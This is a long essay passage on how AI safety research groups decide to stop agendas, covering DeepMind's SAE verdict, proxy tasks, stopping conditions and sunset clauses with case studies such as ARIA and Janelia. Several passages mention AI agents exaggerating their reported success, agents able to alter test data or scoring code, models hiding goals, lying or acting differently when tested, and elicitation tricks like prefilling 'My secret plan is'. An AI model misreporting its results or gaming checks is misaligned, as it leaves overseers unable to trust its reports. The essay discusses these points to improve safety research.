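A commenter on the March 2025 post argued that the team had not tested what SAEs are for. A linear probe learns from labeled examples of a human concept, so it is close to the ideal tool for finding that concept. An SAE is trained without labels, and its appeal is that it might reveal the concepts a model itself uses. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the one in the dataset, an SAE could capture the model's concept perfectly and still score worse than the probe. The commenter thought a fairer test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

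Smith and colleagues had already conceded some of this in the post. They were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the SAEs might have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. Poorly learned concepts could be fixable, but if harmful intent is not such a combination, that might count against the whole approach.

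The team's reason for stopping holds whichever explanation is right. People want to detect harmful intent, and SAEs did this worse than a tool that needs far fewer resources. That is a good reason to move researchers to other work, but it doesn't show whether SAEs accurately describe a model's own concepts. A group that cares mainly about that question should use a test like the commenter's.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the same discussion that interpretability is most valuable when nobody can collect labeled data that isolates the problem. Marks and colleagues had worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. They used SAE features to remove that reliance without any labeled data about gender. But Marks acknowledged that a simple technique based on deleting words also performed well, so the task was easier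 than it had seemed. The argument could still be right for harder problems, but supporting it would require finding a problem on which the simple techniques fail.

### Whether proxy tasks exclude deep science

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected more broadly in the discussion of the December essay that choosing research for its foreseeable impact, or for a payoff within ten years, steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before working them out.

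Ngo later said that most of this criticism was aimed at other kinds of safety work, and called the team's approach "significantly more principled" than that work. Ngo wanted more research that might explain something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognize before relying on it. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the March post, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people believe such work can greatly reduce the risks from AI.

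The essay also accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. Team members disagree about how much of it to do, but they agree that some part of the field should do it. They claim that too many interpretability researchers already do it because it is the work those researchers find most appealing. The team admits that it is hard to tell how crowded the most ambitious work is.

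The two-week limit is easier to assess than the ten-year horizon because its effect depends on how quickly good ideas first show promise. If a sound idea takes one week on average to show promise, it has an 86% chance of doing so within two weeks under the model from the previous section. If it takes eight weeks on average, the chance is only 22%, or 39% with a two-week extension, so a strict limit would discard most good ideas.

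The team answers that people can treat the limit as a check-in date. They can continue if they have new ideas or see progress, as long as they decide to do so deliberately. They can also try a different approach to the same problem, and give themselves longer when experiments are slow. These exceptions make the rule more reasonable but also easier for an enthusiastic team to evade.

The essay includes a good counterexample to its own advice. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supervised a project on the personality that chatbots adopt as assistants. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this personality. DeepMind's team accepts that looking for proxy tasks from the start might have failed. It thinks Lindsey's team can work with looser limits because it has early access to new models and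 unusually good judgment about what to pursue. That may be true, but most researchers who ignore a time limit also believe they have good judgment.

### When the proxy drifts from the goal

A proxy task can go wrong in the same way as reconstruction error did. If researchers optimize hard enough for any measure, they may get better at the measure without getting closer to the goal, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind discusses several proxies that could mislead people in this way.

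| Real goal | Proxy task on today's models | How success could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future models from behaving differently in tests | Suppress a current model's awareness that it is in a test | The change to the model might itself cause the bad behavior |
| Find hidden goals in powerful AI systems | Train a model to have a secret goal and ask people who don't know it to find it | They might find suspicious training documents that a real case would not include |
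| Detect deception by future systems | Catch current models lying, for instance about having faked a test | A detector might recognize only lies that the model admits to in its reasoning |

The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, to try the method on different kinds of data, and to change the task when it no longer serves the goal. This is sensible, but it relies on researchers who may be pleased with their scores to notice the problem. A more reliable check would be to keep a second proxy task that nobody on the project optimizes for. If scores rise on the first task for several months but stay flat on the second, the group has reason to suspect it is only learning the first task's quirks.

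A method can also stop working because the models change. One commenter described writing the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. This works surprisingly well on current models, but smarter ones may recognize the trick. The commenter suggested testing the method now on a model that researchers have taught about the trick. In reply, someone on the team supported building models to test a narrow prediction like this one, but doubted that exploring such models more freely would reveal much about real systems. They would much rather study a real model that already showed the problem, if one existed.

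### What laboratories have done with SAEs since

In December 2025, three weeks after its essay, DeepMind's team released a large new set of SAEs. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the set covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The team used the Matryoshka technique to reduce feature absorption. It said fundamental research on such tools was still a low priority, but it hoped other researchers would find these useful. The release is consistent with the team's earlier verdict, although building so many SAEs must have taken considerable work.

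*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, describes using SAEs to investigate models that had picked up bad behavior from further training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing had earlier compared a model before and after that training and looked for the features that had changed most. DeepMind still recommends SAEs for this kind of exploration.

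Anthropic has continued to use SAEs to investigate worrying behavior in its models. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as valuable but unwieldy. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or other things irrelevant to safety. Researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic therefore trained an SAE on the average activations over a whole turn of a conversation. A language model acting as judge preferred the new SAE's features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to identify a particular turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the ordinary ones. The study compared only SAEs, so it can't show whether either kind is better than having a language model read the conversation.

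Some Anthropic researchers have also developed an alternative. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it helped them trace the model's habit of answering English prompts in Russian to faulty training data. The tool's descriptions sometimes include false details, so the researchers checked their conclusions by other means. Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author, had also led the study of SAEs on 113 tasks.

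This tool, like an SAE, learns by reducing reconstruction error. That is a fine way to train it, but low error doesn't prove that it works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested it on a practical problem by having AI agents investigate how someone had deliberately misaligned a model. Agents with the new tool were better than the baselines at finding the root cause.

So far, DeepMind's decision does not look like a false stop. Laboratories still find SAEs useful for exploration, as the team predicted, and none of this work shows that they have transformed interpretability. But a breakthrough becomes less likely if large groups scale back their work on SAEs, so its absence is weaker evidence that the decision was right than if everyone had kept trying.

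### AI agents as a way to test agendas

Good baselines take a lot of dull work. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each of five ordinary methods on 113 tasks, or more than 5,600 combinations, not counting changes to the amount or quality of the data. AI agents that write code and run experiments make this much less work for people. A three-person group could ask them to try every simple alternative to its favorite method, including those nobody in the group would enjoy working on.

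Researchers can also test whether a tool helps by using agents in place of human users, as in Anthropic's test. They can give the same agent the same problem with and without the tool, as often as they like. Because they planted the flaw in the problem, they can score the agent's answer without relying on its assessment of itself.

That account may be too favorable, and exaggeration makes a group more likely to continue with methods that don't work. Suppose an agent reports success for 80% of methods that work and 10% of those that don't. A positive report then multiplies the odds that a method works by eight. If exaggeration raises the 10% to 40%, a positive report only doubles the odds. A group that doesn't know about the exaggeration will continue with many methods it should drop.

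Agents can also lead a group to stop too early. If they fail to find a better version of a method, the group may conclude that the idea is exhausted, even though a more skilled researcher might have found one. An agent's failure is more informative if it has recently solved a similar problem with a known answer.

When agents make experiments easier to run, people also have more results to check. A group that runs ten times as many tests but has no more time to read the results will either fall behind or start trusting the agents' write-ups. It should set aside time for checking before it orders more experiments. It can save some of that effort by keeping the test data and scoring code where the agents can't change them, and by reading the scores before the write-ups. Someone still has to decide whether the task was a good proxy, and running more experiments doesn't make that decision easier.

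## Stopping conditions and stage gates

Google DeepMind's team ran a test that could count against its agenda, but it worked out what the result meant only after seeing the scores. This team was willing to act on bad news, but a less willing one could have blamed the task, then the training data, then the size of the model, and carried on for years. A stopping condition makes such excuses harder. It is a result or event, written down in advance, that ends an agenda or forces a decision on it. Funders and companies often attach these conditions to stage gates, which are fixed points at which a project needs a new decision before it receives its next round of funding.

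### The parts of a stopping condition

A usable stopping condition specifies what the group will observe, the threshold, the date, the person who must act, and what happens if that person does nothing. "We will stop if the method turns out not to be useful" commits nobody to anything because it specifies none of these.

The observation in a stopping condition is usually a score on a proxy task, which an outsider should be able to reproduce from the same data. The threshold should be a number. The condition also needs a date, because without one a group that misses its threshold can say it needs more time. The person who acts on the condition needs authority over the agenda's money and staff, and preferably a job that doesn't depend on the agenda.

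In most organizations, a research agenda continues by default because the payroll runs every month whether or not anyone has reviewed the work. If the budget instead closes unless someone signs a renewal, the people who want to continue have to make their case. Unlike in a programme that ends on a set date, the result determines whether anyone needs to make that case.

A stopping condition can either end an agenda automatically or require someone to decide what to do. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, object that fixing a condition in advance gets in the way of diagnosing what has gone wrong. This objection is fair when an event could mean several things. If a rival group publishes a similar method, for example, the right response might be to stop or to join forces, so the condition should only require a decision. An automatic end makes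 more sense when a group fails a test it designed to be decisive, because the group will be tempted to explain the result away. Automatic endings will tend to produce more false stops and fewer false continuations than forced decisions.

### An example for an interpretability agenda

Suppose six researchers begin work in January 2027 on a tool that describes a neural network's internal activity in plain English. They are betting that it will help investigators find goals a model conceals. To test this, an outside group takes 60 copies of a model and trains a different hidden flaw into each. An AI agent investigates every copy twice, in separate runs with the same computing budget. In one run it uses ordinary methods, such as questioning the model and training linear probes. In the other it can also use the new tool. The score is the number of flaws the agent finds only with the tool, minus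 the number it finds only without it.

| | Final test | Early check | Overtaken by general AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Score on the 60 copies, which the researchers never see | Score on 20 practice copies | Results of a new general-purpose model on the practice copies, without the group's tool |
| Threshold | Below 6 | Zero or below | It finds at least 18 of the 20 flaws, or builds a tool of its own within a week that scores as well as the group's |
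| Date | 30 June 2028 | 30 September 2027 | Every quarter |
| Who acts | The research director, who doesn't work on the agenda | The research director | The research director |
| What the condition does | Ends the agenda | Forces a decision within two weeks | Forces a decision within two weeks |
| Default | The computing budget closes on 31 July and the staff move to a project named in advance | Work stops until there is a written decision | Work stops until there is a written decision |

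The threshold of 6 is a compromise between the risk of passing a useless tool and the risk of rejecting a useful one. Suppose the two runs disagree on 40% of the copies. If the tool is useless, each run wins about half of the disagreements and the score should be near zero, but it will reach 6 or more by chance about 13% of the time. If the tool lets the agent find an extra 20% of the flaws, the score will average 12 and will fall below 6 about 8% of the time. Raising the threshold to 10 would cut the first risk to 3% but increase the second to 30%.

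A group that gave its agenda a 40% chance of being sound should lower this to about 6% after failing the final test, or raise it to 82% after passing. In the worked calculation above, stopping made sense once belief fell below 20%, so the test is informative enough to justify ending the agenda automatically after a failure.

The group should also write down when it may repeat the test. It could allow one repeat if the outside group finds a fault in the test, such as a leaked list of flaws, and reports it before anyone sees the score. A score of 5 is still a failure, even if it looks close to passing.

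General AI progress could make the agenda unnecessary even if the tool passes the final test. If a new model can find nearly all the flaws by ordinary methods, investigators may no longer need the tool, or they may need harder flaws to test it on. This condition therefore requires a decision but doesn't automatically end the agenda. If a model can build an equally good tool in a week, the researchers' idea was probably right, but six people don't need to spend another year on it.

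### Whether advance rules help

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six ways to reduce escalation of commitment. Participants made an investment, received bad news about it and then decided how much more to put in. Pala and colleagues summarize the techniques and results.

| What the experimenters did | Money committed after bad news |
|---|---|
| Asked for a detailed list of each option's advantages and disadvantages | No clear reduction |
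| Asked for minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if missed | Lower |
| Reduced the pressure on participants to justify themselves | Lower |
| Told participants that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No clear reduction |
| Told participants that others would judge how they made the decision | Lower |
| Told participants that others would judge how well their first investment did | Higher |

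The result for minimum targets supports stopping conditions, but the experiment may not be reliable. Researchers later ran two experiments on accountability, keeping the materials and procedures as close as possible to the original, and found no effect from either kind of accountability. The second used a stronger treatment and more participants. Neither retested minimum targets.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave senior executives a similar problem. The executives were strongly biased toward continuing with failed new products, so the researchers tried five remedies. Two drew attention to information the executives might have neglected, one to the uncertainty and possible bad outcomes of the launch and the other to other uses for the money. Two were stopping rules, one that the researchers set and one that the executives wrote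 for themselves at launch. The last was to hand the decision to someone new.

The rule imposed by the researchers and the switch to a new decision maker worked best. Better information did little, apparently because the executives interpreted it to fit what they wanted to do. The rules they wrote themselves also did little, which is discouraging for a research group that plans to write its own stopping conditions. People who believe in a product may choose a threshold it can easily meet, or feel entitled to revise a rule they wrote. A group could specify what to observe, which takes technical knowledge, and let a funder or board member choose the threshold.

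Evidence is mixed on whether information helps people abandon a failing plan. Pala and colleagues told business students that a supermarket strategy they supported was performing badly, then let them invest up to €1 million more in it. Students given no further help invested an average of €624,000. Those given a list of factors the company should monitor invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested €433,000. Only the reduction with the diagram was clearly significant, and the two aids did not differ significantly from each other. Writing down what an agenda depends on may therefore help a little, even without a rule for when to stop.

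Bringing in a new decision maker can also fail. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) varied whether managers had made the original decision to launch a product and how promising it had first looked to them. Managers who had initially liked the product tended to stick with it after bad news, even if someone else had launched it. A new judge might therefore do better to read the latest results before the original proposal. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested separating first and later decisions in a real organization and found support for it only under some conditions.

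Stopping rules may backfire. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave MBA students a case about a maker of car emission valves. Half of them played the manager who had launched a new valve, and half played a manager who had taken over from someone else. Some students read that the valve's market share had to reach a minimum, and others received no such rule. All of them then learned that the share had slipped, to 23.75% in the first experiment, where the minimum was 25%, and to 9.5% in the second, where it was 10%.

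| Students | Continued, with a stopping rule | Continued, without one |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, launched the valve | 77% | 67% |
| First experiment, took over | 69% | 36% |
| Second experiment, launched the valve | 65% | 60% |
| Second experiment, took over | 56% | 25% |

The rule called for stopping in every case, but most of the students who had a rule continued. Among students who took over, the rule roughly doubled the proportion who continued. Liang argues that students came to treat the minimum as a target. A share of 23.75% looks poor next to the company's original ambitions but close to the 25% minimum, and people try harder when a goal seems near. The differences among students who had launched the valve were too small to be significant.

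These were classroom experiments, and the scores were near misses by design. Nobody knows how far below the threshold a result must be before the effect disappears. Still, research groups should expect near misses, because people choose thresholds they think they have a reasonable chance of reaching. Liang's students were also free to ignore the rule. Their behavior is therefore a good argument for the automatic default in the example above, under which a score of 5 closes the budget whether or not anyone feels that 5 is bad.

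Stopping conditions can also protect a leader's reputation. Charles Dorison and Ariella Kristal studied leaders who publicly promise to change course under specific conditions. In Georgetown University's *Research Explores How to Maintain Trust When Pivoting From Failing Projects*, Dorison reports that such a promise helped leaders keep people's trust when they later abandoned a project. Explaining the sunk cost bias to people was surprisingly ineffective. At the start, however, the promise made leaders seem less confident and left their followers less motivated, which may be a serious drawback for a group that is still recruiting.

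### Stage gates at ARPA-E and AstraZeneca

ARPA-E, a United States agency that funds risky energy technology, makes grants that it can stop. Congress told it to start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure" those that miss their milestones, as quoted in *INSIGHT ISSUE 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable maker Prysmian. The agency gives its program directors unusual freedom to do this. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists their authority over projects among the agency's most important features, and Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* notes that a manager can quickly end a project that isn't progressing.

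In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data to study how program directors used this freedom to abandon projects, or to shrink or extend their budgets or schedules. The directors made changes often, especially to schedules, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. The projects they cut back were less likely to produce early research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts.

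We would expect this last finding if directors were good at spotting weak projects. But a cut can also disrupt a project that would otherwise have published something, and the comparison can't separate these explanations or show how many of the abandoned projects would have succeeded later. The study does show that a public funder can routinely change course mid-grant. A safety funder could copy the schedule changes fairly easily, but milestones would be harder, because a safety group has to argue about whether its proxy task measures anything meaningful, whereas an engineer can measure how much energy a new battery stores.

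AstraZeneca's experience seems to offer stronger evidence that gates improve results. The drug company reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010, a period when its productivity was below the industry average. As BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) explains, it had been bringing more compounds than its competitors into late development, but more of them were failing there. From the review, the company drew five questions for deciding which projects should go ahead, which *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) calls the five Rs:

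- Does the project have the right target, meaning a part of the body's chemistry that really drives the disease?
- Does the drug reach the right tissue?
- Is it safe enough?
- Has the company identified the right patients?
- Does the drug have the right commercial potential?

By AstraZeneca's count, the share of its drug candidates that made it from nomination to the end of phase III, the last large trials before approval, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

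We can't credit the five questions with all of this improvement. They were part of a broad change of research strategy that began in 2011. The company also adopted new methods for choosing targets, modeling doses and testing safety, which should have produced better candidates even if nobody had changed how projects were stopped. It also tried to build a culture of "truth seeking", which would help with any decision. A company that starts from an unusually bad period will often improve somewhat by chance. The people who reported the improvement were all employees and shareholders.

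BioCentury also objects that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a company's candidates rest on new biology and succeed 2% of the time, while the rest use familiar biology and succeed 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is 11%. If it drops all the new biology, the rate rises to 20%, even though the company is no better at judging any particular drug. AstraZeneca's gain may be real and large, but a success rate alone can't show how much of it came from better stopping. A gate could also raise the rate by rejecting many good drugs along with the bad ones.

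### ARIA's cancelled machine learning strand

ARIA, the British public research funder, cancelled part of its main AI safety programme shortly before a stage gate. The programme, Safeguarded AI, aims to use advanced AI to build systems whose safety people can verify mathematically. Its TA1 strand develops the mathematical tools, and its TA2 strand was supposed to develop the machine learning needed to use them.

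TA2 had two phases. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA paid up to five teams in the first phase to spend 3.5 months preparing full proposals for the second. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then offered £18 million to a single organization that would host the whole strand. Anyone could apply by the deadline of 1 October 2025, including teams that had not been funded in the first phase.

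Meanwhile AI was progressing faster than the programme's designers had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, programme director David "davidad" Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same for four or five models in a row. Dalrymple now thought many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon appear in general-purpose models anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

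Dalrymple mentioned to Nora, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant, ARIA's chief technology officer, that the second phase would more likely than not end with no winner. Cancelling it so close to the deadline had not occurred to Dalrymple. Then Ant asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Once Dalrymple realized this was a real option, they agreed quickly and called Ilan, the chief executive, who replied, "Great, let's do it." ARIA explained the decision publicly in late November but had probably made it by the end of September, since applications were still open at the time.

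The effort went into TA1. ARIA had planned to use the mathematical tools mainly to check the control of physical systems, but now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and even informal knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified, to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now rely on. Dalrymple expected work on information technology to give quicker feedback, and so to bring benefits earlier if AI was going to change society sooner. ARIA also planned to release the tools openly so that AI companies could train models on them, which might make those models better at using the tools.

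ARIA stopped because of general AI progress, as in the last column of the example above, but it had no written condition for this. If it had promised to review TA2 whenever two leading models in a row beat its forecasts, someone would probably have asked Ant's question months earlier, before so many applicants had prepared proposals. The first phase alone may have taken up to 17.5 team-months, though ARIA paid for that work and some of it may be useful elsewhere.

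Several things made this stop easier than most. ARIA had not yet awarded the £18 million, so no team depended on the money. Dalrymple still believed in the programme's vision and could put the effort into another strand. Nobody had to say that the original idea was wrong, and the two senior people who could have resisted the stop supported it.

The decision could still prove to be a false stop. ARIA had wanted a nonprofit with strong governance and security to develop these abilities. General-purpose models may acquire the same abilities in companies that have neither the governance nor the interest in using them this way. Someone could also argue against almost any safety agenda by forecasting that "it will happen by default", so that forecast needs some support from measurements, as it had here.

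In August 2026, ARIA's page still listed TA2 as cancelled. Since the cancellation, frontier models have become much better at long software tasks and formal mathematics, which supports Dalrymple's forecast about capabilities. There is little public evidence so far on whether the broader set of tools has achieved more than TA2 would have.

### No Lean Season

The charity Evidence Action ended its No Lean Season program because of a test result. The program offered small loans to poor families in rural Bangladesh so that a family member could travel to find work in the hungry months before the harvest. It grew out of a randomized trial in which small travel subsidies led many more people to migrate, and their families ate better. But when Evidence Action tested the program at a larger scale in 2017, the loans did not clearly increase migration or income.

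The charity stopped seeking new money for the program, changed how it delivered the loans and ran another trial. The results were again disappointing. The charity closed the program in 2019, citing both these results and operational problems after parting with its local partner.

Evidence Action tried one plausible fix and ran a new test to judge it. It could also see that the program was failing at an early step. The loans could only raise incomes if they caused more people to travel, so once migration had failed to rise, there was little point in waiting for better income figures. A safety group can look for a similar early step in its own argument. For example, a debate procedure meant to help people supervise AI systems first has to help judges choose true answers more often than they would without it.

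Safety groups can't copy the rest so easily. Evidence Action could compare similar villages with and without loans, and higher income was close to its ultimate goal. A group with a new interpretability tool can randomize who uses it, but it will still measure success on today's models.

### How stopping conditions fail

People often reinterpret a threshold once they have missed it. For example, Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest that someone who receives bad news about a product's market share may decide that market share matters less than they thought, even though the news contained no evidence about its importance. A research team can do the same with a proxy task it considered important when it expected to pass. The team should therefore write down at the start why it chose the task and what would count as a fault in it, so that it can later compare its excuses with its original reasoning.

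Repeating a test weakens its threshold even if the number stays the same. In the interpretability example, a useless tool has a 13% chance of passing once. If the group may make up to three attempts, each with fresh copies, the chance that a useless tool passes at least once rises to 34%. Each new attempt might seem reasonable on its own, especially after a score of 5.

Groups may also choose a target they would probably reach even if their agenda were unsound. Suppose a team promises to stop unless it improves its tool's reconstruction error by 10% in a year. It would have a 90% chance of passing if its agenda were sound and an 80% chance if it were not. If the team starts out 40% confident that the agenda is sound, it should move to 43% after passing and 25% after failing. Both are above the 20% stopping threshold calculated earlier, so even failing the test wouldn't justify stopping. Before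 accepting a condition, a funder can ask how likely the team would be to pass if its central idea were wrong. If the team would be almost as likely to pass as if the idea were right, it needs another test.

Funders encourage researchers to set safe targets if they treat a demanding stopping condition in a proposal as a sign of low confidence, or if they punish honest failure, as in Manso's model of innovation. Biyalogorsky and colleagues quote a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak who instead praised a product team that had rightly given up on its own idea, calling the project "the world's fastest failure".

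A stopping condition can fail simply because nobody checks it. Liang cites research on product development in which no team reported using a stopping rule, and a group that does write one can easily forget it during a busy year. A condition about general AI progress is especially easy to neglect, because it depends on news from outside the agenda and may need checking several times before anything happens. An AI agent could run the quarterly test in the example and send the scores directly to the research director. In a group of three, everyone may work on the agenda, so the scores would have to go to a funder or a colleague at another organization.

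## Time limits and sunset clauses

A stopping condition does nothing if everyone forgets to check it. A sunset clause avoids this by ending an agenda, team or program on a set date unless someone renews it. Nobody has to notice that the work is going badly or agree on what a test score means. But the clause also ends good work if nobody makes the case for it in time.

### How the default changes

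The term "sunset clause" comes from American state government. Texas law sets a date on which a state agency will cease to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years (Texas Sunset Commission, *Sunset in Texas*, 2024). *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* (McNeely, 1994) points out that it is much easier to kill a bill than to pass one. This normally protects an agency, because its critics must pass a bill to close it, but under a sunset clause its supporters must pass one to keep it open.

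A sunset clause can cause the same reversal in a small research group where two directors must agree on any change. Either director could previously keep an agenda going by refusing to stop it, but under the clause either can end it by refusing to renew it. As with the two reviewers in the first section, requiring both votes to keep an agenda means the group continues fewer agendas that should stop but stops more that should continue. If either director could renew an agenda alone, the clause would have no effect, because either could still keep the agenda going.

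An end date can apply to several different things, and some of them can outlast the others.

| What has the end date | Example | Length | What can continue afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project | A DARPA research program | 3–5 years on average | The teams that did the work, on other projects |
| A leader's term | A DARPA program manager | Usually under 5 years, at most 6 | The agency, and sometimes the program under a successor |
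| A team working in one area | A research area at the Janelia campus | 15 years, as first planned | The campus and its shared facilities |
| A team's main funding | A US engineering research center | 10 years | The center, if it finds other money |
| A whole organization | A focused research organization | About 5 years | Its data, tools and spin-off companies |

### DARPA's program managers

DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, puts time limits on both its projects and the people who run them. According to DARPA's *Our Research*, about 100 program managers run roughly 250 programs, which last three to five years on average. At that rate, about 50 to 80 programs end in a typical year. A former manager writes in the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) that managers can stay at most six years and wear badges showing their expiration dates. Most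 serve for less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*.

When a program ends, DARPA moves the money to other priorities and the manager typically takes a job elsewhere. The researchers mostly work for universities and companies, so they keep their employers and presumably much of their equipment, but they have to find other funding.

The two limits probably reinforce each other. A manager can't spend a decade defending a favorite program, and a successor has only a few years to try ideas of their own. As in the escalation experiments, a successor may also find it easier to drop a failing program, and sometimes a good one. DARPA itself emphasizes the urgency that short terms create. That effect is plausible, but nobody has compared DARPA with an otherwise identical agency that has permanent managers.

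Short terms also have drawbacks. DARPA has to replace about a fifth of its managers every year, according to *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*. It also loses people who know why a program succeeded or failed, and warns readers of its archive that those people may no longer be available to answer questions. A safety group with fixed terms should have people write down what they learned before they leave.

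A term limit for the leader makes most sense at a large institute or a funder. In a three-person group, the founder may be the only person who can lead the agenda, so replacing the founder would probably end it.

### Janelia's fifteen-year research areas

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) runs its own laboratories at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. In 2019 Janelia's director and HHMI's president announced that each new research area there would last 15 years. Rubin and O'Shea explained in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* that, without pressure from management, the campus had drifted toward maintaining its successful programs and taking fewer risks. They planned to have three areas at a time and replace one every five years.

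Their reason for a fixed date applies well to AI safety. They wrote that nobody can know in advance how long a field will need Janelia's support, or notice as it happens that the support has started to yield less. If an area did well, other funders would take it up. If it had made no breakthrough in a reasonable time, Janelia should perhaps admit defeat. In either case, Janelia could leave without first deciding whether the area had succeeded.

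Rubin and O'Shea also planned to give new group leaders five years, and another five if they passed a review. Group leaders could then compete to take their HHMI funding to another institution. Those who failed the ten-year review would receive about $1.5 million over two years. Janelia's tool-building groups and shared facilities had no comparable end date and would serve whichever research areas came next.

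Neither of the two new areas will reach 15 years. McMurray reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (June 2026) that Janelia would close both, which began in 2019 and 2022, to make way for whole-brain imaging of a small transparent fish. Gerald Rubin called the investigators "first-rate" but said the programs no longer met Janelia's standard of doing work that wouldn't happen elsewhere. Six to eight rodent laboratories have about three years to wind down, and each of their leaders will get $1 million in transition funding. Janelia offered other laboratories the chance to adapt their work to the new projects.

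Two of the scientists who have to leave said they felt betrayed. One complained that four or five years was long enough to set up difficult experiments but not to publish many papers from them. Janelia bars its group leaders from outside funding, so they may also look weak to universities that expect recruits to have won grants.

Janelia's leaders dropped two respectable programs for one they thought better, which few institutions do. But the 15-year rule contributed little to this decision, because they made it eight and eleven years before the programs were due to end. Some staff had evidently understood the 15 years as a promise, while the leaders treated it as a maximum. A group that sets an end date should tell new hires whether the work can end sooner, for what reasons, and with how much notice.

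### Engineering research centers after their federal money ended

In 1985 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding engineering research centers, university groups that work closely with industry. At first the funding had no time limit. The ERC Association's *NSF Program Management* recounts that the White House budget office asked for one, and that companies wanted an early review to weed out weak centers. NSF settled on 11 years, later reduced to 10, with reviews in the third and sixth years. If a center failed a review, NSF reduced its funding gradually over two years to protect students from a sudden cut. A center that completed its term could compete against new proposals for a second.

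Most early directors expected to win new awards. Of the 13 centers in the first four groups to complete their terms, ten applied again and three won. Only one of the three, a biotechnology center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed a second full term.

Most of the National Science Foundation's Engineering Research Centers (ERCs) outlasted their NSF funding. Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, found that 27 of 33 still existed. By 2019 the count was 39 of 47, according to the ERC Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering*.

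Many of the survivors were much smaller, however, and two of the 27 had only one or two faculty members left. Among all the centers that answered the survey, including some that had closed:

- more than 80% had less money than before
- 62% had fewer faculty members
- 57% had fewer graduate students
- 70% had fewer undergraduates

Most surviving centers said their universities gave them adequate equipment and facilities. Some earned money by charging outsiders to use their laboratories and test equipment. Most also did more short-term, applied research, because companies valued fundamental work but generally wouldn't pay for it.

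The cap therefore freed NSF's money for new centers, but left universities, companies and other agencies to decide whether the old ones deserved to continue. One director resigned and closed a center when its term ended. The companies on its advisory board asked the university to find a new director and reopen it, and by 2010 it was healthy again. A safety agenda has far fewer potential backers. MIRI's former Agent Foundations researchers, for example, struggled to raise money after leaving. A ten-year or two-year cap set by such an agenda's main funder would therefore probably end the work more often than NSF's cap did.

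### Organizations built to close

A focused research organization is a temporary nonprofit that builds one thing a scientific field needs, such as a dataset or a new instrument. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches these organizations, says in *Get involved* that they last about five years. In their final years they release their results, license inventions to companies or set up new organizations to continue a service. Convergent expects the staff to find good jobs because they will be the leading experts in a new field, but this assumes the project succeeds.

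The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, published a proposal recommending that such organizations have preset end points so they don't drift from their purpose or grow stale. The proposal also suggested bringing likely users together near the end, and licensing or publishing the organization's intellectual property.

Convergent began in 2021, so the oldest organizations it launched are at most about five years old. Convergent's head said in an interview with the Federation of American Scientists that it had launched ten and that the early ones were "in full swing". Most of what is known about whether they will close on time, and what will happen to their staff and equipment, therefore still comes from plans rather than outcomes.

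Convergent discourages applicants from going straight for the biggest intellectual challenge in their field and prefers tools and infrastructure. A safety group could use this format to build a shared collection of deliberately misaligned models for testing detection methods, because the collection would remain useful after the group closed. The format suits a theory of aligned agents less well, because if the theory is half-finished after five years, the people who understand it may be the only asset worth keeping.

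### State sunset laws

*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) reports that Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976 and that 36 states had one by 1982. These laws cover agencies, boards and sometimes legislation, so they are only a rough guide to research. But they provide hundreds of examples of what happens when something expires unless it is renewed.

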